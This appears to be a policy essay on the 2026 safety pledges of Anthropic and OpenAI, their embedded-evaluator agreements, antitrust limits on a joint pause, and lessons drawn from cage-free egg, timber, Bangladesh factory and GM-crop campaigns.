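The fourth explanation is the companies' own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares, and American elections were due in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that the companies were using safety to build a "moat" that smaller competitors could not cross. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader loses less than its competitors if everyone slows down at once.

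The content of the pledges partly supports this view. The companies chose their own evaluators and faced no penalty for breaking their word. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the centre. Kokotajlo thinks the talk of caution served to "dissipate and redirect this political will". Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give his worry some support. In them, voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict regulation once nearly every company had joined.

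But Anthropic had been preparing its share sale for months, so the sale doesn't explain why the pledge came in September rather than June. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed its next model, a more expensive step that Amodei announced eleven days after the shares began trading. He could still have been hoping to influence Congress, where the Democrats were about to take control, but he asked for strong laws. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted authorities to be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models, states to be free to go further than federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied. A large company can afford such rules more easily than a small one, so the proposal fits Rolfes' theory about competitors better than it fits the theory that Anthropic wanted to avoid regulation.

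Comparing the companies gives only weak evidence of what prompted the pledges. Marchers had also targeted xAI, but Musk offered three words of support and no commitment. This counts slightly against the campaigns as an explanation and slightly in favour of the share offerings, because xAI's owner had already gone public in June. OpenAI and Anthropic had vocal staff, recent security incidents and upcoming share offerings, so comparing them with xAI can't show which of these mattered. Drafts of Amodei's essay and the dates of executives' meetings would be more informative.

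### How long Anthropic's promises last

Anthropic dropped an earlier promise only months before it made the new ones. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

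Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. It repeated the argument in June, saying that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic also doubted that rivals could trust each other, because training runs are easy to hide and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

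This is a reasonable argument, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, more capable models had come closer and competition had intensified, so the promise was likely to be harder to keep. People who defend voluntary policies say they were partly meant to test practices that regulators could later require, which works even if a company can change its mind. The policies are therefore useful to legislators, but an investor or campaign group that traded something for the promise can't rely on them.

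Anthropic's delay of its next model in November is nonetheless close to what the old policy would have required, except that the company now decides when a delay is necessary. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety and security improvements are not good enough by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is a better sign of commitment than an essay, because the company gives up the work those staff would otherwise have done.

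Even so, the delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. After examining the company's internal data for about eleven weeks, METR estimated in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If the company made no progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. METR was unsure of its estimate and gave a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At the bottom of that range, the company would still make about 60 weeks' worth of progress in the year.

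Neither company stopped releasing models. They said they meant to slow the pace rather than halt, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

### What happened to the evaluators

Anthropic began carrying out its promise within about five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR but excluded some categories, such as the internal design of its models.

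METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress was a separate project that began earlier, but it shows how such access can work. METR published a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. It also had to leave out findings that had most informed its view of the risks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admitted, "We redacted a lot." He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't check how much of the missing material they apply to.

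In early October, between the promise and the first agreements, OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear. OpenAI said that it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". The three dispute this and say they never got a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

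Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the firings may discourage employees from talking to evaluators, since few will want to risk their jobs by misjudging what they may say. Wang feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The firings are the clearest sign in 2026 of a developer restricting contact with moderate outsiders. But OpenAI gave a suspected leak as its reason, and no protest or boycott seems to have been involved.

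NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that in October the three also worried that OpenAI would retreat from its promise on evaluators, and that the company denied it would. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They had much less access than an employee has.

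| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Six METR staff, plus work with SecureBio and Accenture | Six Apollo staff for four months, Transluce for six weeks, and teams from METR and Goodfire |
| Main limits on access | No model architectures | No internal chat, and mostly pre-approved employees |
| Publication | No company veto over METR's risk analysis | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not unfavourable findings as such |

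Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

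More seriously, none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such checks were the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run.

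The agreements still have some value. Apollo will be able to examine unreleased models and training data, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers should at least learn that it did.

OpenAI also changed how it described the commitment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the assessments supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls for independent assessments but not for employee-like access, so OpenAI can say it kept the accord without fulfilling Altman's pledge.

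Developers made little progress toward setting standards together, and by early December there was no sign that they had set up a body to do so. Amodei had written that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while waiting for laws. The nearest thing to a standards body was the AI Evaluator Forum, which was drafting best practices. Its chair, Stosz, said that even its members were unsure what the companies meant by embedded evaluators. Without agreed standards, each company can decide for itself what counts as employee-like access.

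### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

American antitrust law also gave developers that wanted to slow down together a reason to hesitate. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, their customers would wait longer for better products, and a good motive might not protect the companies in court. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared this legal risk. Amodei also called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

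This helps to explain why the staff letter was addressed to Washington. Sinofsky had objected that the signatories' companies could "just stop". Each company can legally stop by itself, but a joint promise to stop is legally riskier, and many who want a slowdown think only a joint one would work. The legal risk did not prevent all discussion. OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. But the risk does give executives a convenient reason not to go further. It does not excuse weak evaluator agreements, which each company can improve on its own.

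*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and describes four ways to organise this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share an auditor whose findings would make them all pause, or pause because the law requires it. An agreement among competitors probably carries the most antitrust risk, and a legal requirement the least. Without such a law, only the voluntary option needs no agreement between companies, and it depends on continued public pressure.

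## Which lessons from other industries carry over to AI

Campaigners have changed how supermarkets buy eggs and how hardware chains buy timber. Jamie Harris argues that negotiation and pressure have changed companies in several industries, and that AI safety groups can learn from those campaigns. Companies can also act much faster than legislatures. One objection is that vague pledges are easy to win because companies give up nothing by making them, so a long list of them may be worthless. Four campaigns help show when companies kept their promises, and how far AI developers resemble those companies.

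### Cage-free eggs

Animal groups ask food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by a fixed date. Most large American grocers and fast-food chains agreed in 2015 and 2016, and many chose 2025 as their deadline. More than 2,700 companies worldwide had made the pledge by June 2025, according to Bollard and Buckland (2025).

In the discussion of *Cage-free in the US*, staff of The Humane League, an American animal group, say they negotiate with a company privately first and campaign in public only if it makes no progress. They sometimes end a campaign by agreeing to take down their public materials if the company reports its progress. Other groups, such as Compassion in World Farming, put companies in touch with cage-free suppliers and give awards to leading companies, according to *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a non-profit that does research for animal advocates.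 A food company can therefore get help from one group while another threatens it, and it knows what will end the threat.

The fulfilment rate for companies' cage-free egg pledges was high until the main deadline, in 2025. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reported in August 2025 that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024. Faunalytics found that this figure was 93% by February 2026, but that companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by 2025.

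These percentages are also shares of companies, not of hens, as a reader pointed out to Betts in *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*. If nine small chains each use a million eggs and keep their promise, while one large chain uses 91 million and breaks it, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but the chains that kept their promise use only 9% of the eggs. The reader also noted that the figures include companies that kept their promise late.

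Several very large companies fell behind. Walmart promised in 2016 to require certified suppliers and have a third party monitor them (The Christian Science Monitor, *Wal-Mart pledges commitment to cage free eggs by 2025*). But cage-free eggs made up only 20% of egg sales in its American stores in its 2022 financial year, and both Walmart and Kroger said they would miss the 2025 deadline (WATTAgNet, *Walmart, Kroger will not meet 2025 cage-free commitments*). Monitoring revealed the shortfall but didn't prevent it. Kroger cut its goal to 70% by 2030, and campaigners were protesting against it again in May 2026 (Greene, 2026, *Outrage Grows in Chicago and Atlanta as Kroger Faces Backlash*). A similar campaign got the grocer Ahold Delhaize to set a new deadline, though one as late as 2032.

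Both grocers blamed a shortage of cage-free eggs, with some justification. About 75% of American egg facilities would have to be cage-free for all the retailers to keep their pledges, according to *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production*. The share of hens living cage-free has risen from 6% in 2015 to only 46%. Campaigners reply that the grocers had ten years to order the eggs and that farmers build cage-free barns when large buyers commit to buying the eggs.

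How much of the increase the campaigns caused is uncertain, because ten American states have also passed laws against cages. The best evidence is a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which found that each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, after controlling for legislation. If the effect is additive, a hundred pledges would raise that share by 3.5 points.

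A second campaign by the same movement has done far worse. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to meet five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space and slower-growing breeds. Companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with pledges due had reported no progress. Cost doesn't obviously explain the gap, since Faunalytics estimates that production costs rise by 6% to 22% for the chickens and at least 8% to 19% for the eggs. The chicken campaign is younger, but it also asks for five changes at once, which makes it harder for companies to comply and for outsiders to check.

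### Old-growth timber at Home Depot

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) and its allies wanted Home Depot, the world's largest home improvement chain, to stop selling wood from old-growth (never-logged) forests. RAN thought the company's partial promise about redwood in 1997 was inadequate. In October 1998, protesters demonstrated at 75 Home Depot stores in one day, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*.

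Krill, who organised RAN's old-growth campaign, writes in *Felling the Lumbering Giants* (2001) that there were more than 600 demonstrations in all. Activists used the shops' intercoms to tell customers which aisles held old-growth products, and a protester in a bear costume fastened himself to the rafters of a Toronto store. When the head of Home Depot Canada later met RAN, she said the bear, which she remembered as a "monkey", was what had first made her take notice of the campaign. She also told the group that a commitment would follow within months. In this case, a disruptive protest got an executive's attention and didn't stop her from meeting the group behind it.

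The asset manager Trillium and the As You Sow Foundation applied pressure as investors. They filed a shareholder proposal to end old-growth sales, wrote to about 4,000 of the largest shareholders and telephoned 150 institutions. The proposal got 11.8% of the vote in May 1999, according to E Magazine's *Making Change, One Share at a Time*. The Global Nonviolent Action Database instead reports a nine-to-one vote in favour of ending the sales, probably a misreading of the same result.

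Three months later, Home Depot promised to eliminate "wood from endangered areas" by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) called the commitment major "if somewhat vague". Greenpeace publicly praised it as potentially very significant. The company could afford the change, and Grist reported that its chief executive said it would absorb any added costs without raising prices.

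Home Depot had worried about losing business to rivals that still sold old-growth wood. To address this, campaigners contacted its ten largest competitors straight after the announcement. Lowe's, the biggest of them, promised a stronger and faster policy within two months. Two large home builders gave in a week before protests against them were due to start.

The company then did much of what it had promised. By 2003 more than 70% of its products were free of old-growth wood, though it had promised to finish by the end of 2002. Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) credits the company with cutting its purchases of Indonesian wood by more than 85% and building a system to trace the wood in all its products, even hammers. Home Depot also spent six months brokering an agreement between Chilean loggers and environmental groups. Trillium's staff met senior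 managers every year to discuss progress. Trillium had an interest in presenting its own proposal as a success, but annual meetings five years after 600 demonstrations are hard to reconcile with the view that pressure destroys dialogue.

RAN called Home Depot's progress "impressive" but said the company had failed to lead the market away from old-growth wood, and hinted at new protests, according to TTJ's *Do better on sustainable wood, greens tell Home Depot*.

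The vague wording let Home Depot keep its promise on paper for more than twenty years. In 2022 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, complained that the company still had no definition of an "endangered" forest. It argued in *Home Depot* that the policy did almost nothing to keep the company from buying wood from Canada's northern forests.

Home Depot had told investors that it required Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification for wood from the Congo Basin. *Failing the Forest* (2024), by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), an outside group that investigates environmental crime, disputes this. It found that none of the Congolese wood in certain doors sold to American consumers could have come from an FSC-certified forest.

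In 2022 a shareholder request for a report on deforestation won 64.66% of the vote at Home Depot, according to PRI's *Report on deforestation at THE HOME DEPOT, INC*. A year later the board had announced only that it would respond by January 2024, according to NRDC's *Home Depot's Shareholders Should Oppose Board Leadership*. In 1999 the company had conceded within three months of a vote in which a shareholder request won less than 12%. The company had new leaders by 2022 and the two requests differed, but the earlier protests probably explain much of the contrast.

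### Factory safety in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and labour groups had already drafted a safety agreement for the country's factories, but only two companies had signed it. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered some 1,600 factories.

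The Accord was a contract, unlike the egg and timber pledges. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and did twice, winning a settlement of more than $2 million from one company. Labour campaigners pressed brands to sign, and the unions, which had also demanded the change, sat with the signatory brands on the body that ran the agreement.

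By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections after five years, though most were behind schedule. Walmart and Gap refused to join and helped set up a less binding scheme, which also reported that most repairs were complete. This makes it hard to tell how much the Accord's legal force contributed beyond the inspections and the shock of the disaster.

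AI developers have signed no comparable agreement with their critics. The closest equivalent is the set of conditions OpenAI accepted from two attorneys general, and it is officials who can enforce those. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators does have similar timing, since it followed the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, an accident seems to have made companies accept something that they or others had already proposed.

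### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops pressed both retailers and governments. Friends of the Earth ran leafleting and media campaigns against supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999. Farmers, consumer and religious groups joined the opposition, and Green parties in several governments supported it. Other activists destroyed trial crops, which made field research more expensive.

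In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which amounted to a European moratorium. The effect lasted, and by 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. GM crops have no fulfilment rate like the one for eggs, but these figures suggest that governments largely enforced what the campaigners wanted.

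Charlie Harrison, who studied this history for its lessons about AI and has taken part in AI protests, thinks the retail campaigns strengthened a trend already under way. Several countries had banned approved GM crops in 1997, before the supermarkets acted. News about mad cow disease and the cloned sheep Dolly had also turned the public against tampering with food, although neither involved GM crops. Harrison estimates that the protests raised the chance of a moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This range is only a rough guide, based on his own judgement after a few weeks of reading and a survey of six historians.

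The GM case also shows that campaigners can win everything they ask for and still be wrong. The scientific consensus is that GM foods are safe, and Harrison accepts that Europe regulated them too heavily.

### How AI developers compare

Eight features seem to have helped in these cases. AI developers fully share few of them.

| Feature | Why it worked | Do AI companies share it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
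| Precise demand | Everyone can see whether the company complied | Yes for reports and named testers, much less for "safe" development | 64% fulfilment for eggs, 6% for the five-part chicken pledge (Faunalytics) |
| Outside verification | Exposes false or empty claims | Partly: METR has wide access at Anthropic, but OpenAI's assessors don't check whether it follows its own safety practices | EIA disputed Home Depot's claim about Congolese wood |
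| Deadline | Gives campaigners a date on which to return | Sometimes, as with the Seoul commitments | Ahold Delhaize set a new date after a campaign; xAI published 102 days late |
| A rival to switch to | Customers can leave at little cost | Yes, but the rival may be less careful | Supermarkets could replace GM ingredients with ordinary ones |
| Exposed brand | The public knows whom to blame | Yes for ChatGPT, less so for models inside other companies' products | Home Depot conceded after more than 600 demonstrations (Krill) |
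| Secondary targets | Partners have less reason to resist | Partly: business customers are promising, banks less so | Boise Cascade gave in when buyers left; SOC's letters to underwriters did not delay Anthropic's listing |
| Affordable compliance | Conceding costs less than fighting | Yes for testing and disclosure, no for a long pause alone | Home Depot absorbed the cost (Grist) |
| Reward for complying | The company gets some peace or praise | Partly: groups that want a halt keep protesting | Elliot Callender continued his hunger strike after Anthropic announced a six-week delay |

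The reward may be the hardest part to reproduce, because companies don't always want praise. A campaigner who used to work with British supermarkets recalled that one was reluctant to advertise its ban on trimming hens' beaks, because customers might be angry that it had once allowed the practice. An AI developer that announces it has fixed a dangerous fault has the same problem, so it might prefer a quiet end to the campaign over a press release.

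The egg and timber campaigns also both ran into supply shortages. Home Depot and its competitors all wanted FSC-certified wood at the same time, and there was not enough of it. AI developers that promise outside evaluation will draw on a small number of qualified people. Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to METR, and if Google, Meta and xAI made the same promise, the evaluators might not have enough staff for all of them. Campaigners would do well to find out whether all the companies they are pressing could comply at once, because if they can't, the companies will have a good excuse for missing the deadline.

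### Business customers, cloud suppliers and insurers

According to Faunalytics, experienced animal campaigners consider pressure on business partners one of the most reliable ways to get a resistant company to give in. For AI developers, the most promising partners to pressure are probably the organisations that buy their models. A hospital or a city government has its own reputation to protect, can usually get a similar model elsewhere, and could require published safety tests in its next contract.

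Suppose outside testing would cost a developer $10 million a year, and each hospital contract brings it $1 million in profit. The developer gains by agreeing if it expects refusal to lose it more than ten contracts. If campaigners demanded a delay that cost $1 billion, they would need the support of more than a thousand hospitals. These invented figures show why customers are better placed to win disclosure than a pause. Customers also care most about errors and leaks that would harm them directly, so they may have little interest in tests for more distant dangers.

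Cloud suppliers, which rent developers the computers they train on, have more power but less reason to use it. Amazon would damage its own investment by cutting off Anthropic, as would Microsoft by cutting off OpenAI. Google sells cloud computing and is itself a developer. A supplier might still agree to a modest measure, such as requiring customers to report serious incidents, because the reports would also help protect its own machines.

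Insurers would share some of the campaigners' aims, since they lose money when a client causes harm. They could charge less to developers that pass outside tests, or refuse to cover those that won't take them. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for the gravest risks of AI. A rich company can also do without some kinds of insurance. So far, the clearest case of insurers using this power in the disputes over AI is their refusal to cover The Midas Project, a critic of the developers.

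### The missing certificate

All three kinds of partner would need a simple way to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A shop can ask its supplier for FSC-certified timber without knowing anything about forestry. No comparable certificate exists for the safety of an AI developer, and developers have not agreed on standards for the outside evaluators they give access to.

The timber industry also shows how a certificate can go wrong. American forestry companies set up their own, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. According to Krill, members of the trade association at first counted as complying automatically. Campaigns against these companies had not led them to join the FSC, which environmental groups supported. In *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006) concluded that this was because relations with the groups were hostile and the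 companies wanted to keep control of the rules that applied to them.

This is some of the best evidence that campaigns can hinder cooperation. The companies responded to pressure, but they chose a partner they could control over the one campaigners wanted. Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because many European companies joined the FSC, and Krill also attributes European demand for FSC wood to activists. Pressure also improved the industry's scheme. Trillium Asset Management says the scheme became stricter over the years, although many environmentalists still trusted it less than the FSC.

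AI developers could easily do the same. OpenAI has already linked its outside assessments to the White House Accord, whose terms fall short of what Altman had promised. A campaign that attacks every evaluator who works with a developer would make an undemanding, industry-run certificate more attractive to developers. Moderate groups therefore have good reason to agree on a standard early and to get large customers to ask for it by name.

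### Pausing while rivals continue

Timber campaigners learned early that a victory over one company can move the damage elsewhere. After RAN campaigned to save a Californian redwood forest, builders turned to cedar from British Columbia. When RAN persuaded a logging company to spare one part of British Columbia, the company moved to another part farther north. So RAN pressed the big retailers, which bought wood from all of these places.

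A pause by one AI developer could likewise give the lead to a less careful rival, as Scott Alexander feared. AI campaigners can't use RAN's solution, because no small group of retailers sells nearly all AI models to the public. Developers sell directly to millions of people and businesses.

Acting alone also carries different risks for an AI developer than for a grocer. A grocer that switches to cage-free eggs pays more for them and may lose some customers, and in one American study 55% of consumers would not pay anything extra. But it can switch back without having fallen behind its competitors in expertise. A developer that stops training for a year may permanently lose its lead, along with the researchers who want to work on the strongest models. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading company will accept a short pause on its own, but none of the four cases gives much reason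 to expect a long one.

Campaigners who want a long pause have more to learn from Europe's GM moratorium, which governments imposed on every company at once. But those governments had less to lose than governments would by pausing AI. GM crops offered shoppers little, whereas many people use AI daily. Few officials saw developing GM crops as a contest with a rival power. Harrison considers the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause.

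### Whether lost profits would move AI developers

Harrison also doubts that consumer campaigns could stop AI development, for three reasons. The developers were not seeking short-term profit, and OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022. AI has so many uses that a boycott would be hard to organise. Many people use the models free of charge, so a company loses little when they leave. Supermarkets, by contrast, have small margins and quickly notice when shoppers go elsewhere.

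His first reason is weaker than it was. Anthropic now has public shareholders and OpenAI is expected to follow, so a fall in revenue would hurt their share prices. But investors who buy shares in a company that spends enormous sums on future models have already accepted that profits may come late, and Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its founders. The variety of uses for AI makes a general boycott difficult but gives campaigns many business customers to approach.

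Harrison's doubts apply mainly to stopping development. He thinks campaigns could get developers to adopt particular safety policies, and cites Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. After the work became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The demand was narrow, and giving up one contract did not threaten the company's main business. The pressure also came from staff, not consumers.

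The older cases are a poor guide to how campaigns affect relationships with a company's staff. Harrison points out that opponents of GM crops had no allies to lose inside Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seed. AI safety groups have allies at every leading developer, and some of them have already won changes. Tactics that worked against Monsanto could drive away some of an AI campaign's best supporters.

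### What advice follows

Campaigners and investors should ask for dated commitments that outsiders can check, without words like "endangered" that the company can define as it likes. They should then keep checking for years. This advice deserves the most confidence. Companies targeted by the egg and timber campaigns let their pledges slip when they had to pay for them, and companies pressed by Climate Action 100+ set distant targets more readily than they changed their spending. xAI's late and weakened framework suggests that AI developers behave similarly. A vague pledge is worth little by itself, but Home Depot's gave investors a reason to meet its managers every year and ask what had changed.

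It also seems wise to negotiate privately before going public, and to tell the company exactly what would end the campaign. The Humane League's record and the bargaining theory both support this, but nobody has compared it with other approaches under similar conditions, so confidence should be moderate at best. The advice works less well for AI, because a moderate group can't call off the groups that want development to end.

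Pressing business customers to demand outside testing is promising but almost untried with AI developers. A campaign to make a single developer pause for a long time is unlikely to succeed, and campaigners would probably do better to seek a joint agreement or a law.

All of this advice is based on campaigns that people remember because they achieved something, and forgotten campaigns that failed might share the same eight features. Campaigners or their allies also wrote many of the accounts. The cases are better evidence of how companies get out of their promises than of whether an AI developer will make one.
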